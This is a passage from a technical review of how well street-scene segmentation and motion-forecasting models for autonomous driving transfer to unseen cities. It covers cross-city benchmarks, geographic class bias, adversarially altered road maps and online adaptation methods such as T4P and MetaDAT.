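| HGFormer (2023) | Transformer | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| REIN (2024) | Foundation model | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| SIFR (2026) | Two foundation models | 67.6 | 78.5 |

SIFR combines CLIP with DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels. It leaves both models unchanged and trains only the layers that combine their features and produce the segmentation. Special training methods for ResNets, an older type of network, added less than four points on average between 2018 and 2022. Moving to transformers and foundation models added much more, just as a better network had helped more than adaptation in the four cities.

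The comparison gives only an upper limit on the transfer gap, because it includes no model trained on BDD100K or Mapillary. A perfect local model would score 100, so SIFR's gap is at most 21.5 points on Mapillary and 32.4 on BDD100K. In 2018 the same limits were 43.0 and 51.4. The true gaps are probably much smaller, because real local models also make errors.

More than a third of Mapillary's images with a known location come from Europe, which also makes it an easier test of new places. BDD100K includes many images taken at night or in bad weather, which may partly explain the lower score on that dataset. On a separate set of images taken in difficult conditions, SIFR scored 83.7 in fog but 57.9 at night.

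Pretraining seems to provide most of this robustness. When SIFR was trained for segmentation only on video game images, it scored 62.5 on BDD100K and 72.0 on Mapillary, well above the older networks trained on real German streets. Synthetic images can also imitate a particular city. Those from *CityGen* raised a top-down segmentation score from 43.5 to 50.8 in a transfer from Singapore to Boston.

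Adapting a foundation model to unlabeled target images may add little over fine-tuning it on source labels alone. Adapted models generalize almost as well as fully supervised ones, but models fine-tuned only on source labels can also do well. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) compared the two approaches and found that adaptation helps less when the synthetic source data is better.

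Pretraining data complicates such tests. *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) avoided DINOv2 because DINOv2's developers had used Cityscapes to select pretraining images. This matters most when Cityscapes is the target. In the table Cityscapes is the source, so the larger uncertainty is whether the pretraining images already covered streets like those in the test.

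### Which classes still fail

An average over 19 classes can rise while a few classes are still segmented poorly in some parts of the world. To look for such differences, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) sorted 10,547 Mapillary images by continent in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*. They tested networks that were trained on Cityscapes and outline each object separately. For every real object, they measured the overlap (IoU) with the best prediction of the right class, or counted zero if there was none, and then averaged these values. The table shows the results for OneFormer with a Swin-L backbone, a strong transformer but not a foundation model like DINOv2.

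| Class | Europe | North America | South America | Asia | Oceania | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
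| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Scores for cars and people are nearly the same everywhere, but scores for buses, motorcycles, riders and trucks are much lower in Africa. All the images come from one dataset with one set of labeling rules, so this comparison isolates the effect of location better than comparing Cityscapes with Street View does. Distance is again a poor predictor of scores, since bus scores in Oceania are almost as high as in Europe and well above those in North America. The African figures are uncertain because they come from only 154 images, with 80 buses and 24 bicycles.

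In most of these failures, the network found the object but gave it the wrong class. Nair and colleagues tested this by merging classes that look alike, so that a bus labelled as a car still counted as correct. The score for African buses rose from 0.17 to 0.52, almost matching the 0.54 in Europe. Merging motorcycles with bicycles reduced the difference between Europe and Africa only from 0.22 to 0.12.

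Many African buses are minibuses, which look like large European cars or vans. Nair and colleagues note that European annotators might have labeled them as cars. If so, the network's output is correct under the Cityscapes rules, and the error comes from differing definitions of a bus. A few labeled images from Africa could correct this, but unlabeled ones couldn't. Nair and colleagues suggest using broader classes, such as "four-wheeler", when a model must work in a new region without retraining. However, a planner could then no longer tell a minibus, which may stop at any moment for passengers, from a private car.

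The failure on buses also depends on the network. Faster R-CNN, an older detector trained on Cityscapes, drew slightly better boxes around buses in Africa than in Europe (average IoU of 0.36 versus 0.30).

Newer pretraining reduces regional differences but doesn't remove them. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a relative difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa on a general test of geographical fairness, down from over 17% for the earlier DINOv2 model. The test doesn't involve street segmentation, so it can't show whether the newer model would recognize a minibus.

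Vehicle types with no labels in the source city are harder to segment. Open-vocabulary models can be used for these types because they compare image features with the written name of a class. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, trained such models on only seven Cityscapes classes, including cars and people but not buses or motorcycles, and tested them on all 19. The best model scored 53.1 on BDD100K and 60.0 on Mapillary, about 15 and 18 points below SIFR, which was trained with labels for every class.

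Labeled street images still helped these models a lot, even when the images came from another country. One of the models, CAT-Seg, averaged about 32 on three sets of street images after training on 118,000 general photographs with labels for 17 of the 19 classes. It averaged 49 after training on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with labels for only seven classes.

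## Accuracy of motion forecasting in unseen cities

A motion forecaster that works only from tracks and a lane map can overfit to the roads and traffic of the city where its training data was collected, even though the unfamiliar look of buildings and shop signs in a new city can't affect its forecasts.

### What a forecaster can overfit to

A forecasting model may learn to extend a car's past path and make little use of the map. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues observed in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) that in most Argoverse 1 training samples, a car's past motion contains enough information to predict its future. A model can therefore score well on Argoverse 1 without learning much about lane shapes, then fail in a city where roads bend more sharply.

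The frequency of turns also matters. Feng and colleagues found that 54% to 68% of paths in the Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes forecasting data are straight, but turns are about twice as common in Waymo's data as in the other two. They trained and tested MTR, a large forecaster, on nuScenes, and its brier-minFDE was 2.6 on straight paths and about 4.8 on left and right turns. On Waymo's data, the errors were 2.1 on straight paths and 2.6 to 2.8 on turns. Waymo's dataset is also more than 50 times larger than nuScenes, so the frequency of turns probably explains only part of the difference.

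Small differences in how drivers accelerate add up over a six-second forecast. Vasudevan and colleagues fitted maximum accelerations of 1.5 m/s² for Pittsburgh and 2.0 m/s² for Boston to nuPlan data. In six seconds at these rates, a car starting from rest travels 27 m in Pittsburgh and 36 m in Boston. A model that has learned Boston's acceleration could predict the correct lane but place a Pittsburgh car 9 m too far ahead, unless another of its predicted paths is slower.

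Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the turn that crosses oncoming traffic is the left turn in Boston and the right turn in Singapore. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) lists Singapore's rule that drivers turning right must give way to oncoming cars. A forecasting model trained in Boston may have learned that cars turning left often wait in the junction and cars turning right seldom do, but this pattern is reversed in Singapore.

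*RetroMotion* (2025) found that its model's paths stayed on the road better in right turns than in left turns on Argoverse 2, which contains only right-hand traffic. The researchers replaced the last four seconds of each predicted path with a quarter circle to the left or right, then had the model revise the path to fit the road. The revised paths had an average on-road score of 0.85 for left turns and 0.91 for right turns. The researchers suspect that right turns are easier because they are more common in right-hand traffic. But the quarter circles already scored 0.64 on the left and 0.76 on the right before the revision, so the shape of the roads may explain the difference without any bias in the model.

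Accuracy may also depend on who drew the map. Many junctions have no painted lanes, so the mapmaker decides which paths turning cars should follow. A forecaster that learns to follow one company's lines may do worse with another's. A model that isn't given such lines may rely on routes from its training data instead. Poh and colleagues describe a wide, unmarked junction in Boston where camera-based planners followed the one path that the training drives had taken across it.

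### The cross-city test in nuPlan

Feng and colleagues ran their AutoBot test in Boston, Singapore and Pittsburgh, using 10,000 training samples per city. The table shows brier-minFDE for every pair of cities.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

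The local model has the lowest error in every column. The transfer gaps are 1.7 and 2.5 in Pittsburgh, 0.5 and 1.3 in Boston, and 1.4 and 1.3 in Singapore. The Singapore model's best path in Pittsburgh ends on average at least 1.5 m further from the true endpoint than the local model's, even after allowing for the score's probability penalty.

Driving side can't fully explain these gaps, because the Boston model has a larger gap in Pittsburgh (1.7), where traffic also keeps to the right, than in Singapore (1.3). The Pittsburgh model has a much smaller gap in Boston (0.5). Transfer between the two cities may be uneven because the Pittsburgh recordings include most of the situations found in Boston as well as others that Boston lacks. Pittsburgh's local model has the highest error of the three local models, which would fit more varied traffic, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

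Driving side may still contribute. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to left-hand traffic. In each American city, its error is 0.8 higher than that of the model trained in the other American city. Added error from learning on the opposite driving side could explain this pattern, but so could anything else peculiar to the Singapore recordings.

The evidence from driving policies is also mixed. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained on Singapore data drove on the left in Boston and hit another vehicle head-on. But a policy that Wu and colleagues trained on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, almost the same as the 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore.

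The AutoBot matrix comes from one small model with 1.5 million parameters, and Feng and colleagues give a single value for each pair of cities, without error bars. Repeated training runs might change the smallest gap, 0.5, by a meaningful amount. nuPlan has no official split for forecasting, so streets shared between training and test samples may have inflated the gaps.

### Boston and Singapore in nuScenes

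Manas and colleagues partially checked this by training forecasters on one of the two nuScenes cities and testing them on both, repeating each experiment five times. Their simplest baseline draws the map and tracks as a top-down image and chooses among 415 preset paths. The next table gives its errors in meters, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Trained in | Score | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
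|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Average error, best of 5 paths | 2.19 ± 0.02 | 2.60 ± 0.07 |
| Singapore | Average error, best of 5 paths | 2.68 ± 0.08 | 2.20 ± 0.06 |
| Boston | Final error, most probable path | 10.13 ± 0.11 | 10.95 ± 0.18 |
| Singapore | Final error, most probable path | 12.18 ± 0.26 | 9.83 ± 0.15 |

The transfer gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs, so chance in training doesn't explain them. For the best of five paths, the gap is 0.49 m in Boston and 0.40 m in Singapore, or about 20% of the local model's error. In nuPlan, the gaps between the same two cities were about 60% of the local error. The two scores measure different things. A fixed set of paths also limits the local model's accuracy, which makes the relative gap smaller.

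For the most probable path, the gap is almost twice as large in Boston as in Singapore. The smaller amount of training data from Singapore may explain part of the difference.

### Transfer between datasets

Feng and colleagues also trained three forecasters on each of three whole datasets. The table shows each model's brier-minFDE and number of parameters.

| Tested on | Trained on | AutoBot (1.5 million) | Wayformer (16.5 million) | MTR (60.1 million) |
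|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 3.36 | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | 4.35 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 3.73 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Argoverse 2 | nuScenes | 4.48 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 2.51 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 6.89 | 7.16 | 7.38 |
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 4.43 | 4.80 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 2.47 | 2.10 | 2.13 |

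These gaps reflect much more than a change of city. The training sets contain about 32,000 trajectories from nuScenes, 180,000 from Argoverse 2 and 1.8 million from Waymo. The companies also chose different vehicles to predict, and differences in track noise and in how the maps were drawn may remain even though Feng and colleagues standardized the data.

The amount of training data affects the size of the gap. When Feng and colleagues limited every dataset to 30,000 samples, an AutoBot trained on Waymo had a gap of 1.1 on Argoverse 2 and 1.0 on nuScenes. With the full datasets, these gaps fell to 0.7 and 0.4, but the gap from Argoverse 2 to Waymo rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0. The nuPlan cities had only 10,000 samples each, so larger training sets might shrink some of the gaps between them too.

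Transfer also depends heavily on its direction. Wayformer trained on Waymo's American recordings comes within 0.06 of the locally trained model on nuScenes, although many nuScenes scenes are from Singapore. The gap is 5.1 when the nuScenes-trained model is tested on Waymo. The nuScenes-trained model is a weak reference because its training set is small, so the small gap on nuScenes doesn't show that a model trained on American data would match a well-trained local one in Singapore.

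Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict such differences from the data alone. They trained a network on 24 datasets to summarize each scene as 32 numbers, then measured how poorly the distribution $q$ of the training dataset covers the distribution $p$ of the test dataset:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(z)\,\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

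The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose roundabouts make up 10% of scenes in city A and 0.1% in city B, and all other scenes are alike. The divergence is 0.37 for a model trained in B and used in A, where roundabouts are far more common than in its training data, and 0.10 for a model trained in A and used in B. For real datasets, Westny and colleagues found a divergence of 358 from Waymo to nuScenes and 36,602 from nuScenes to Waymo.

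Training a forecaster on each of the 24 datasets and testing it on all the others gave 552 pairs. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between dataset divergence and forecasting error was 0.81. The ratio of average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62, so speed is a major difference between datasets but not the only one. The datasets range from pedestrians on a campus to cars on highways. Such obvious contrasts probably raise both correlations, so divergence might predict transfer between two cities less well.

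Physical distance was again an unreliable predictor of how much recordings differed. The study's Chinese highway recordings resembled those from two American highways, apparently because the traffic flowed similarly.

### Roads altered to make forecasters fail

Bahari and colleagues isolated the effect of road shape by altering the maps in Argoverse 1 scenes. They rotated each scene so that the car drives along the $x$ axis, then shifted every map point sideways:

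$$\tilde y = y + f(x - b)$$

The road stays unchanged up to $b$, 5 m ahead of the car. Beyond that point, the function $f$ adds a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples. In one example, the road moves 2 m sideways over the first 10 m of the bend and then continues straight at about 31° to its original direction.

The altered scene must be physically possible to drive through. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $R$ is

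$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which Bahari and colleagues set at 0.7. For a radius of 20 m the limit is 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. If the car was going faster than the limit, they slowed its past track.

For each scene and forecaster, a search tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table shows the percentage of scenes with at least one predicted point off the road.

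| Forecaster | Original scenes | Single bends only | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 63 |
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 82 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule-based model, which follows the center of the lane, stayed on the road throughout, so the altered scenes were drivable. The learned models often continued in the direction of the past track. They also left the road more often on left bends than on right ones, possibly because of an imbalance in the training data.

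To check whether such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues searched 20,000 map sections each from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for the closest matches to the altered scenes. In all four locations, they found real places where LaneGCN's prediction left the road. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often LaneGCN would fail in each location.

The main objection to the experiment is that it searched for failures. The 66% for LaneGCN is the share of scenes in which at least one of 60 alterations caused a failure, not an estimate of its failure rate in Paris. Real drivers may also brake or start to steer before a bend, which would give a forecaster clues that the altered tracks lack. Still, the failures were not limited to one model. When Bahari and colleagues tested the other two forecasters on the scenes where LaneGCN had failed, WIMP's predictions left the road in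 61% of them and DATF's in 82%.

Ten more rounds of training on a mixture of original and altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's failure rate on the strongest alterations from 66% to 46% and the share of predicted points off the road from 23% to 14%. Its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m. The test scenes used the same three families of bends as the retraining, so the improvement on other unfamiliar roads could be smaller.

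### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies hold out places or maneuvers, but few isolate the effect of a city. *DeepUrban* (2026), which uses tracks from aerial video, compared training sets from four locations. Adding other locations improved forecasts, and data from the same area as the test helped, such as American data for an American test.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) trained part of a planner on three nuPlan cities at a time. Leaving out Singapore instead of Boston raised the error in Singapore from 5.40 to 5.93, but the error in Las Vegas, which was in both training sets, rose by almost as much. The higher error in Singapore is therefore weak evidence that the side of the road people drive on affects the planner's error.

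The *Shifts* dataset, from Yandex's self-driving fleet, has 600,000 scenes and separate test sets for unfamiliar conditions. *Shifts* (2021) counts a scene as shifted if its location or precipitation type is absent from training, so a score on all the shifted scenes mixes the effects of place and weather. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses this dataset and also removes left turns, right turns or the fastest drives from the Argoverse 1 training data. It measures how well a monitor recognizes the missing maneuvers, which is different from measuring how much accuracy the forecaster loses on them.

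### Whether larger models narrow the gap

Larger forecasters are usually more accurate within their training domain, but they don't consistently transfer better. In Feng and colleagues' tests, MTR and Wayformer beat AutoBot on nuScenes after training on Waymo. On Argoverse 2, AutoBot had the lowest error of the three and the smallest gap, at 0.7, compared with 1.2 for Wayformer and 1.6 for MTR.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) obtained a result more favorable to large models. They grouped about 45,000 Waymo scenes by the structure of their road networks and kept the most distinctive groups out of training. The table shows brier-minFDE.

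| Forecaster | Parameters (millions) | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 3.22 | 4.15 | 29% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 4.34 | 5.06 | 17% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 3.20 | 3.45 | 8% |
| MTR, reduced | 27.2 | 3.77 | 4.05 | 7% |

The two largest models, MTR and Wayformer, lost the least accuracy on the held-out layouts, but MTR started from a higher error than AutoBot and was only slightly better on those layouts. Wayformer's result is stronger evidence, since it matched AutoBot on familiar layouts and clearly beat it on the held-out ones. The held-out roads were mostly long, straight corridors, simpler than those in training. A basic model that received neither the map nor other traffic did slightly better on them than on the familiar layouts. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once and left transfer between places to future work, so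 the test provides little evidence of how the models would perform in a city with more complicated roads.

Model design may matter as much as size. *STEP* (2025) tested forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 at German roundabouts, where all of them did much worse than models trained on roundabout data. FJMP was about as accurate as Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much less accurate at the roundabouts, while ADAPT generally transferred best. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that Wayformer and MTR transferred fairly well from Waymo to nuPlan. SMART, which represents motion as a sequence of discrete tokens, did poorly, possibly because the tokens lose fine details of movement.

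The size of the transfer gap can also depend on the metric. RetroMotion, trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, had a brier-minFDE of 3.51, slightly better than the 3.60 and 3.63 of Wayformer and MTR after the same transfer but worse than AutoBot's 3.23. The models that Feng and colleagues trained on Argoverse 2 scored between 2.08 and 2.51, so a large gap remains by this measure. But RetroMotion's miss rate, the share of cases in which it did not come within 2 m of the true end point, was 31%, close to the 27% to 30% of those local models. Its larger average error must therefore come mostly from the cases it missed.

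## Training forecasters for unknown cities and adapting them while driving

Developers can try to shrink a forecaster's transfer gap before it reaches a new city by building in assumptions that should hold everywhere, such as that vehicles move smoothly or must stop at a red light. They can also have the forecaster learn from local traffic after it arrives.

### Smooth paths and small models

Most forecasters describe a path as a list of separate positions, which lets them copy measurement noise or predict motion that no car could perform. A polynomial in time with only a few coefficients can describe only smooth paths. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested whether this restriction helps a model transfer between Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion data. They compared their polynomial model, EP (345,000 parameters), with Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) and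 QCNet (7.6 million), which both use lists of positions.

To make the datasets comparable, they first gave every scene five seconds of history and a 4.1-second forecast, the longest that Waymo's 9.1-second recordings allow after that history. They also dropped lane boundaries and junction labels, which Waymo's maps partly or entirely lack. In each scene, the models predicted the path of one road user that was visible throughout and was not the recording car.

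EP has two main versions. EP-Q trains equally on all road users in a scene, as QCNet does, while EP-F gives less weight to road users other than the prediction target, as Forecast-MAE does. The table shows minFDE in meters on Argoverse 2 for models trained on Waymo. The transfer gaps are calculated from the reported errors.

| Model | Trained on Waymo | In-city reference | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
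| QCNet | 1.212 | 0.701 | 0.511 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.369 | 0.792 | 0.577 |
| EP-F | 1.333 | 0.865 | 0.468 |
| EP-Q | 1.196 | 0.922 | 0.274 |

EP-Q has by far the smallest gap, partly because its locally trained version is the weakest of the four. Its error after transfer is only 0.016 m lower than QCNet's, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. QCNet was also at a disadvantage because memory limits forced Yao and colleagues to cut each Waymo scene to 50 road users and 80 map elements.

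Yao and colleagues concluded that models trained on Argoverse 2 transferred better than models trained on Waymo, although Waymo is the larger dataset and they had expected the opposite. When EP-Q moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2, the average error of its top-ranked path rose by 78%, from 0.821 to 1.464 m. In the other direction, it fell by 2%, from 1.161 to 1.139 m. The team suggests that extending Waymo's history from 1.1 to 5 seconds may have moved the difficult maneuvers into the input, leaving an easier task to train on. They also suggest that the lower noise in Waymo's tracks may have contributed.

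These percentages compare errors on two different test sets. When both models are tested on the same set, the transferred EP-Q's error is higher than the local one's by 0.318 m on Waymo and 0.303 m on Argoverse 2. These gaps are almost equal, so most of the apparent reversal comes from Argoverse 2 being harder even for a model trained on it. That fits the first of the two suggested reasons.

### Traffic rules as prior knowledge

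Manas and colleagues built traffic rules into SHIFT, the forecaster they tested between Boston and Singapore. A language model turns rules written in plain English into short programs, which a person checks. For each training scene, the programs mark which of the 415 preset paths obey the rules. The forecaster first learns to recognize the permitted paths. It then trains on real driving, with a penalty for moving its weights $\theta$ away from the values $\tilde\theta$ that it learned from the rules:

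$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta-\tilde\theta)^{\top}\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\,(\theta-\tilde\theta)$$

The matrix $\tilde\Sigma$ records how uncertain each weight was after the first stage, so data from real driving can easily change the weights that the rules left uncertain.

The rules were to stay on the road, stop at red lights, give way at signs and let pedestrians cross. The next table gives the final error, in meters, of the most probable path. The model without rules is the baseline from the earlier Boston and Singapore comparison.

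| Test city | Model | Trained in the other city | In-city reference | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Without rules | 10.95 | 9.83 | 1.12 |
| Singapore | With rules | 10.57 | 9.71 | 0.86 |
| Singapore | SHIFT | 10.09 | 9.45 | 0.64 |
| Boston | Without rules | 12.18 | 10.13 | 2.05 |
| Boston | With rules | 11.76 | 9.92 | 1.84 |
| Boston | SHIFT | 11.21 | 9.61 | 1.60 |

Rules alone helped the transferred models more than the local ones. In Singapore, the rules lowered the Boston model's error by 0.38 m and the local model's by 0.12 m. Errors vary by about 0.2 m between training runs, so the larger benefit for transferred models is plausible but not certain.

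SHIFT also makes the model represent uncertainty from gaps in its learning separately from uncertainty caused by drivers' unpredictable behavior. This seems to reduce error more than the rules do. On the full nuScenes dataset, the final error was 10.31 m for the baseline, 9.57 m for SHIFT without rules, and 9.23 m for SHIFT with them.

All the chosen rules apply in both cities. A rule that varies by city, such as whether drivers may turn on red, would need a separate version for each. Manas and colleagues also note that drivers may not follow the rules, and that their language model performed poorly on rules about timing, such as keeping a safe distance.

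### Other designs for unseen roads

In *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) present GNeVA, a model that predicts several areas in which a vehicle's path may end. The center of each area depends on the map and the traffic, but its spread, which represents uncertainty, depends only on how the traffic has been moving. They reason that uncertainty comes from other road users and not from the fixed road, so an unfamiliar map shouldn't distort the estimate.

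Lu and colleagues tested GNeVA on INTERACTION, a dataset of intersections, roundabouts and highway merges. When trained only on intersections, GNeVA had a minFDE of 1.56 m at roundabouts, about 10% above its error at intersections, which they describe as similar performance. But a version trained on roundabouts had a minFDE of 1.08 m there, so the transfer gap between the two versions is 0.48 m, or 44% of the local error. When GNeVA was trained on INTERACTION or Argoverse 1 and tested on the other, the gaps were 0.28 m on Argoverse 1 and 0.27 m on INTERACTION. There are no results for other models on these transfer tests, so it is unclear whether GNeVA's design reduced the gap.

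Two other approaches change the training procedure. *MetaTra* (2024) simulates an unknown place by updating the model on all but one of the source domains, so that training favors updates that also work on the domain left out. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) first trains a model to fill in hidden pieces of paths and lanes. This pretraining lowered the model's brier-minFDE by 11.8% in cross-domain tests.

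### How traffic labels the forecasts

None of these designs uses data from the new city. Once the car is there, its tracker, the software that follows each road user from one moment to the next, supplies labels without any human work. With a three-second forecast, an update runs as follows:

1. At 10 seconds into a drive, the model predicts every vehicle's path up to 13 seconds. The car stores the inputs.
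2. Between 10 and 13 seconds, the tracker records where the vehicles go. The model keeps making forecasts with its existing weights.
3. At 13 seconds, the recorded paths become the labels for the inputs stored at 10 seconds. The model measures its error on them and adjusts its weights.
4. The adjusted model predicts the paths from 13 to 16 seconds. A fair test scores this new forecast, not the old one that supplied the label.

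Each forecast the model learns from is always at least three seconds old, or six seconds old if it predicts six seconds ahead. A test that ignores this delay can make adaptation look better than it is. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of similar methods for other kinds of time series, calls a test leaky if updates use values that could not yet have been observed. In the example, an update at 11 seconds may use only the first second of the recorded path.

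### Adapting only the last layer

A few seconds of traffic is very little data for a network with millions of weights. One answer is to change only the last layer, which turns the network's features into predicted motion. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, give this layer weights $w$ with a known uncertainty $S$. If the network's features are $\Phi$ and the observed motion is $y$, each observation changes the weights by

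$$w \leftarrow w + K\,(y-\Phi w), \qquad K = S\Phi^{\top}\left(\Phi S \Phi^{\top}+\Sigma\right)^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of motion that the model considers unpredictable. Suppose there is a single weight, and the model predicts that a car will move 5 m in the next half second, but it moves 3 m. If $S$ is 0.4 and $\Sigma$ is 0.1, then $K$ is 0.8 and the next prediction is 3.4 m. At a junction, where $\Sigma$ might be 1.6, $K$ is only 0.2 and the prediction changes to 4.6 m. The model therefore learns less from behavior that is hard to predict anyway.

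The meta-learning happens before deployment. Training performs these updates on source data and adjusts the rest of the network so that predictions improve after them. The updates use only the next time step, so the model doesn't have to wait for a complete path. It adapts to each road user separately.

When the model was moved from a pedestrian dataset recorded on a street in Cyprus to one recorded outside a hotel in Zurich, adaptation reduced the average position error by more than 90% in the time ordinary fine-tuning took to reduce it by 40%. In a move from nuScenes to Lyft, adapting the last layer on a small set of recordings outperformed fine-tuning the whole model once 200 samples were available. When the models learned during the drive, fine-tuning the whole model was slightly more accurate but too slow to run in real time.

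### T4P

In *T4P*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can't learn new interactions between vehicles and roads if only its last layer is changed. Updating deeper layers from path errors alone tends to damage what the model has already learned. In their test from nuScenes to Lyft, updating only the decoder, the part that produces the paths, gave a lower error (minADE of 0.864 m) than updating all layers (0.942 m).

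T4P protects the deeper layers by adding a second training task, masked reconstruction. It hides the past of some road users, the future of others and some lane segments, and the network fills them in from what remains. The car can create these training examples from any completed recording. To solve them, the network must relate vehicles to each other and to the road, whereas the path error only compares its forecast with the one path each vehicle took. With both tasks, updating all layers lowered the error to 0.776 m.

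T4P also keeps a memory of 128 numbers for each road user. A newly seen car starts with the average memory for cars, and each update adjusts its copy to reflect how that car moves. When the scene ends, T4P averages the copies for each type of road user and uses those averages to start the next scene. Without these memories, the error when moving from nuScenes to Lyft was 0.932 m.

The next table shows minADE in meters. MEK is an earlier method that updates only the last layer with a Kalman filter.

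| Transfer | Forecast | Unadapted | MEK | T4P | Reduction with T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION to Lyft | 3 s | 1.391 | 0.746 | 0.391 | 72% |
| INTERACTION to nuScenes | 3 s | 1.047 | 0.892 | 0.537 | 49% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 3 s | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.155 | 33% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 3 s | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.155 | 19% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 3 s | 0.382 | 0.373 | 0.323 | 15% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 6 s | 1.122 | 1.006 | 0.776 | 31% |
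| Waymo to nuScenes | 6 s | 1.153 | 1.117 | 0.996 | 14% |

T4P beat MEK in every test. Adaptive meta-learning usually did worse than both, because the sampling-based layer it requires made the unadapted forecaster much less accurate. It did better than T4P when adapting from Lyft to Waymo, with an error of 0.414 m against 0.515 m.

### New places or new datasets

T4P's largest gain, from INTERACTION to Lyft, probably has more to do with INTERACTION's training data than with a change of city. A model trained on nuScenes has an error of only 0.233 m on Lyft's Palo Alto recordings without adapting, so the traffic there isn't especially hard to predict for a model trained elsewhere. The INTERACTION model's error is 1.391 m, probably because drones and fixed cameras recorded its training data at a limited number of sites.

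After adaptation, the INTERACTION model still has twice the error of the unadapted Waymo model. A developer deploying in Palo Alto would gain more from choosing better training data than from adapting the model there. Forecast length doesn't explain the contrast between transfers, since T4P's gain on the Waymo-to-nuScenes transfer is about 15% at both three and six seconds.

Differences in how datasets record motion can affect the smaller gains too. Lyft provides ten positions per second and nuScenes two. Ivanovic and colleagues found that their nuScenes model at first predicted paths that were too long on Lyft data, which they attribute to this mismatch. Half a second of observation corrected the error. The adaptation worked, but it corrected for a difference in data format rather than in how people drive in Palo Alto. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by converting all data to a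 common time step. However, the three-second tests require interpolating four of every five nuScenes positions, and a model can learn to recognize the artificially smooth motion that results.

The T4P results include no locally trained models, so it is unknown how much of the transfer gap T4P closes. A better test would adapt a Boston-trained model to Singapore within nuPlan and also run the updates on new Boston drives. Any improvement in Boston would come from learning about individual drivers or from more training, not from adapting to a new city.

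### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*MetaDAT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends T4P by preparing the whole network for updates. Before deployment, MetaDAT repeatedly replays a source scene in its original order, makes four updates and measures the remaining error. It then changes the starting weights to reduce this error.

On the road, MetaDAT also adjusts the learning rate $\alpha$, which sets the size of each update. If $g_p$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest at update $p$, the basic rule is

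$$\alpha_p = \alpha_{p-1} + \gamma\, g_p \cdot g_{p-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. When two updates in a row call for similar changes, the product is positive and the steps become larger. When they conflict, the steps shrink. MetaDAT also makes extra updates on unusually difficult cases, those whose error lies more than three standard deviations above the running average. With an average of 0.3 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, these would be cases with errors above 0.6 m.

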